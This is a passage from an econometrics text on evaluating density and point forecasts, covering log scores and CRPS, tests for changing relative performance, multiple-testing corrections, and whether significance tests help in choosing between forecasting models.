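Clark and Ravazzolo (2012), in *The Macroeconomic Forecasting Performance of Autoregressive Models*, compared models with constant and changing volatility on US and British data, using expanding samples. For US GDP growth eight quarters ahead, adding stochastic volatility to a vector autoregression raised the average log score by 0.214 on data to 2007. Extending the evaluation to mid-2011 reduced the gain to 0.060. Over the 14 added quarters, the stochastic-volatility model must therefore have scored an average of about 0.9 lower per forecast than the constant-volatility version.

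Clark and Ravazzolo explain the reversal by looking more closely at their one-quarter forecasts. The stochastic-volatility model's densities had narrowed during the calm decades before 2007, so the recession fell further into their tails than into those of the constant-volatility model. Within a few quarters the densities had widened and the model was scoring higher again. The average gain at one quarter fell only from 0.222 to 0.193.

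They also used the continuous ranked probability score, here without weights, which is much less sensitive to extreme outcomes. With F(z) as the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than z, its formula is

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[F(z) - 1\{y \le z\}\right]^2 dz$$

Lower is better. The next table compares the two normal forecasts under both scores, with signs chosen so that positive numbers favour the narrow forecast.

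| Outcome | Log score difference | CRPS difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.69 | +0.23 |
| 2 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 5 | −8.68 | −0.56 |
| 10 | −36.81 | −0.56 |

The CRPS difference levels off at 0.56, so no single outcome can dominate a long sample. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) prefers the CRPS for that reason, and because it rewards forecasts that put probability near the outcome.

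In Clark and Ravazzolo's results, the recession changed the log scores far more than the CRPS. The table shows the effect of adding stochastic volatility to the vector autoregression at the eight-quarter horizon. Positive log-score gains and CRPS ratios below 1 favour stochastic volatility.

| Series | Log-score gain, to 2007 | Log-score gain, with recession | CRPS ratio, to 2007 | CRPS ratio, with recession |
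|---|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP growth | +0.214 | +0.060 | 0.906 | 0.927 |
| US unemployment | −0.065 | −0.707 | 1.042 | 1.001 |
| UK GDP growth | +0.222 | −1.147 | 0.880 | 0.971 |

For US unemployment, the two scores moved in opposite directions. For UK growth, the log-score figures imply an average loss of about 9 per forecast in the 12 added quarters, similar to the narrow normal forecast's loss when the outcome is 5. Part of this loss may arise because Clark and Ravazzolo calculated the score by treating each forecast as a normal density with that forecast's mean and variance. A stochastic-volatility forecast averages over many possible volatilities, so it has fatter tails than a normal density.

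If the log score and the CRPS agree, the result probably does not depend on a few extreme outcomes. If they disagree, the CRPS result does not invalidate the log score result, because the two tests have different null hypotheses. A forecaster who gave a deep recession almost no probability made a serious mistake, which the log score is designed to penalise.

Researchers can also report results with and without the extreme periods, but the version without them is only a sensitivity check. Dropping extreme outcomes gives the tails zero weight, which favours forecasts that are too narrow.

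### Averages that hide changes in performance

A small p-value for the average does not mean that the same method led throughout, and a large one can occur even when each method led for part of the sample, as in the earlier example of a lead of 0.2 that reverses halfway through. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, describes the fluctuation test, which she and Giacomini published in 2010 to detect such changes. It computes the t-statistic over every run of m consecutive forecasts and takes the largest in absolute value. The critical value is higher than 1.96 because the test searches many runs.

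In that example, with 100 forecasts and independent noise of standard deviation 0.25, a run of 30 forecasts from one half has a t-statistic of about 4.4, which remains significant after a crude correction for the 71 possible runs.

Rossi compares two forecasts of the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar, one from a random walk and one from uncovered interest parity, which predicts exchange-rate changes from the difference between two countries' interest rates. Their mean squared errors were almost the same, 0.0245 and 0.0249, and tests based on average performance found no significant difference. The fluctuation test showed that interest parity forecast better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

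Relative performance can change even if every coefficient in the economy stays the same. Suppose a predictor has a constant effect β on the outcome. If the shocks have variance s² and the forecaster knows β, including the predictor raises the expected log score by about β² times the predictor's variance, divided by 2s². This gain shrinks almost to zero in periods when the predictor barely moves. Rossi therefore recommends testing the forecasts for changes in performance instead of testing the model's coefficients for breaks.

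The fluctuation test works best when one method leads for a long stretch. It can miss a lead that comes and goes with economic conditions. Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, model the score difference directly as a function of an observed variable S, such as GDP growth. In the simplest version,

$$d_{t+h} = \mu + \theta\,1\{S_t \ge \gamma\} + u_{t+h}$$

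The null hypothesis is that μ and θ are both zero, so that neither method forecasts better on either side of the threshold γ. γ is unknown, so the researcher has to search over possible values. The usual critical values do not account for this search, and the threshold has no meaning if the null is true, so the test needs its own critical values. The test applies to log scores and CRPS, and it requires a rolling window.

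Odendahl and colleagues forecast US stock returns in excess of a safe interest rate for 1966–2011. Using the average test and the fluctuation test, they found no evidence that the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, improved on a historical mean. Using their own test, they found that it did when GDP growth was low. A forecaster could use this result by switching methods when growth falls, but could not get such a rule from a finding that one method forecast better in the 1980s.

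A third approach searches over both the date and the length of the period in which one forecast does better. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, tested whether data on individual shop prices help to forecast UK inflation. Their one-sided null hypothesis is that the microdata forecast is no better than its rival at any date or horizon. They examined every sufficiently long interval and used a bootstrap to account for testing so many. The microdata forecast did worse than a simple time-series model at every horizon before 2020 and better at nearly every horizon afterwards.

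### Many tests, and choices made after seeing the results

Forecasting studies often contain hundreds of comparisons. Clark and Ravazzolo's US results include 13 models with changing volatility, each compared with a benchmark for four variables at four horizons. That makes 208 log-score comparisons for each evaluation period. If a researcher tested each at the 5% level and every null hypothesis were true, about 10 would be significant by chance.

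The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.95 for 16 tests and to 3.67 for 208. The correction is valid however the tests are related, but it loses power when they are closely related. It also relies on p-values far in the tails of the normal distribution, where the approximation is least reliable in small samples.

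Borup and Thyrsgaard (2017), in *Statistical tests for equal predictive ability across multiple forecasting methods*, instead extend Giacomini and White's framework to a single joint test. With k + 1 methods, the researcher collects the k average differences between neighbouring methods in a vector and computes

$$W = P\,\bar d^{\,\prime}\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,\bar d$$

where Σ̂ is the estimated long-run covariance matrix. If all the methods have equal expected scores, W approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, and the order of the methods does not matter. The test excludes expanding samples, and Σ̂ becomes hard to estimate when there are many methods. A rejection shows only that at least one method differs from the others. Borup and Thyrsgaard therefore add a procedure that sorts the methods into groups whose members the data cannot tell apart.

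A researcher who tests only the best-scoring of several methods still has to correct for the search. If ten methods are all exactly as good as a benchmark and their score differences are independent, the best of the ten will have a t-statistic of 1.54 on average. The chance that at least one appears significantly better than the benchmark in a two-sided 5% test is 22%. Choosing the best method on one part of the data and testing it on a later part avoids the problem but leaves fewer forecasts for each step.

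The choice of estimation window creates a similar problem, which Rossi and Inoue address by using the largest or the average statistic across windows. They recommend covering windows from 15% to 85% of the sample. Allowing for a search over windows does not always weaken the evidence. In their application to exchange rates, economic models forecast better than a random walk in more cases than earlier studies had found with single windows, often because short windows adapted faster to change. With an expanding sample, the corresponding risk comes from searching over start dates, which Hansen and Timmermann simulated.

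When a test has low power, even one planned comparison can give a misleading significant result. In the earlier example, a method has a true advantage of 0.013 per forecast, and the score differences have a long-run standard deviation of 0.21. With 100 forecasts, the test rejects about 10% of the time. An estimate must be at least 0.041 to be significant, so every significant estimate in the right direction is at least three times the true advantage. About one rejection in twenty favours the worse method. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) calls this a type III error and counts it separately from power.

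### Choosing a forecast

A forecaster must choose a method whether or not a test rejects. Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, argues that this is a decision problem and that hypothesis tests are the wrong tool for it. A test retains the null hypothesis unless the evidence against it is strong, but a forecasting institution often has no reason to favor the simpler model in this way, since running a more complex one takes little extra effort. Kunst also doubts that two methods ever have exactly equal accuracy. In his simulations with ten forecasts per comparison, a 5% test did not distinguish between two simple models in roughly 90% of cases.

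Many researchers nevertheless keep the simpler model unless a test rejects it. In *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, Costantini and Kunst (2018) studied whether this habit improves forecasts. They simulated data, compared two models' forecasts over the second half of each sample, and used the chosen model to forecast one more observation. One rule chose the model with the lower past squared error. Others chose the more complex model only if it had the lower error and also passed a test at the 5% level. Another rule used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which subtracts one from a model's log-likelihood for each parameter.

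The table gives mean squared errors for the final forecast from three of their designs. The default is an autoregression (AR), which predicts from past values alone, and the alternative (ARMA) also uses past shocks. The figures for US output are in units of 0.0001.

| Simulated data | Sample | Always AR | Lower past error | Plus Diebold–Mariano | Plus Giacomini–White | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
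| Strong effect of past shocks | 200 | 1.164 | 0.986 | 1.040 | 1.089 | 0.982 |
| Modelled on US output | 100 | 1.115 | 1.113 | 1.112 | 1.114 | 1.131 |
| Modelled on US output | 200 | 1.037 | 1.041 | 1.038 | 1.040 | 1.041 |
| Modelled on UK inflation | 100 | 0.174 | 0.183 | 0.181 | 0.175 | 0.177 |
| Modelled on UK inflation | 200 | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.190 |

In the first row, the more complex model is correct and clearly better, and requiring a significant test result made forecasts worse. In the inflation design, the autoregression is better, and the tests helped by keeping it. Costantini and Kunst conclude that the Diebold–Mariano step made the inflation forecasts worse, but their own figures show the opposite. For US output, the rules hardly differed. Costantini and Kunst find that adding a test does not systematically improve accuracy, and they consider the Giacomini–White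 version too conservative. Kunst's earlier simulations favored testing more. Adding a test generally improved on choosing by past error alone, because the simple default was a robust forecast.

The 5% level has no special status in choosing between forecasting methods. With one extra parameter, AIC selects the larger model when twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 2. If the parameter is useless, this happens about 16% of the time in large samples, so AIC behaves like a test at the 16% level. A forecaster with no prior preference and no reason to avoid switching would use the method with the higher average score. If t is 1.0, the p-value is 0.32, yet someone who initially considered every size of true advantage equally plausible, in either direction, should now give odds of about 5 to 1 that the leading method is better. If switching means retraining staff or explaining a new model to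 the public, a forecaster can justify requiring a larger lead, but the difficulty of switching should determine how much larger.

### What a large p-value leaves open

When the test fails to reject, the confidence interval for the mean score difference shows whether the data support a claim that the two methods forecast equally well. With 25 forecasts, a mean score difference of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.15. The data are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with one method giving the outcome a density 16% higher on geometric average.

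To support a claim of equality, the researcher has to decide how small a difference would be negligible and then rule out anything larger. If the limit is 0.02 in either direction, the researcher can reject a larger difference at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the mean score difference lies entirely between −0.02 and 0.02. If the methods really are equally good and the score differences are independent with a standard deviation of 0.25, the researcher would need about 1,340 forecasts, more than a century of monthly data, for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger difference.

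Serial correlation makes the problem worse. If each score difference has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before, and the correlation decays geometrically, the long-run variance is nine times the ordinary variance. A hundred forecasts then give about as much information about the mean score difference as eleven independent ones. In *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, Coroneo and Iacone (2024) show that the Diebold–Mariano test loses power as this dependence grows, and that beyond a certain degree of dependence it has no power and rejects true null hypotheses too often. Naive benchmarks, such as the no-change forecast of unemployment, can create such dependence, which makes it harder to show that a forecast is significantly better than a poor benchmark.
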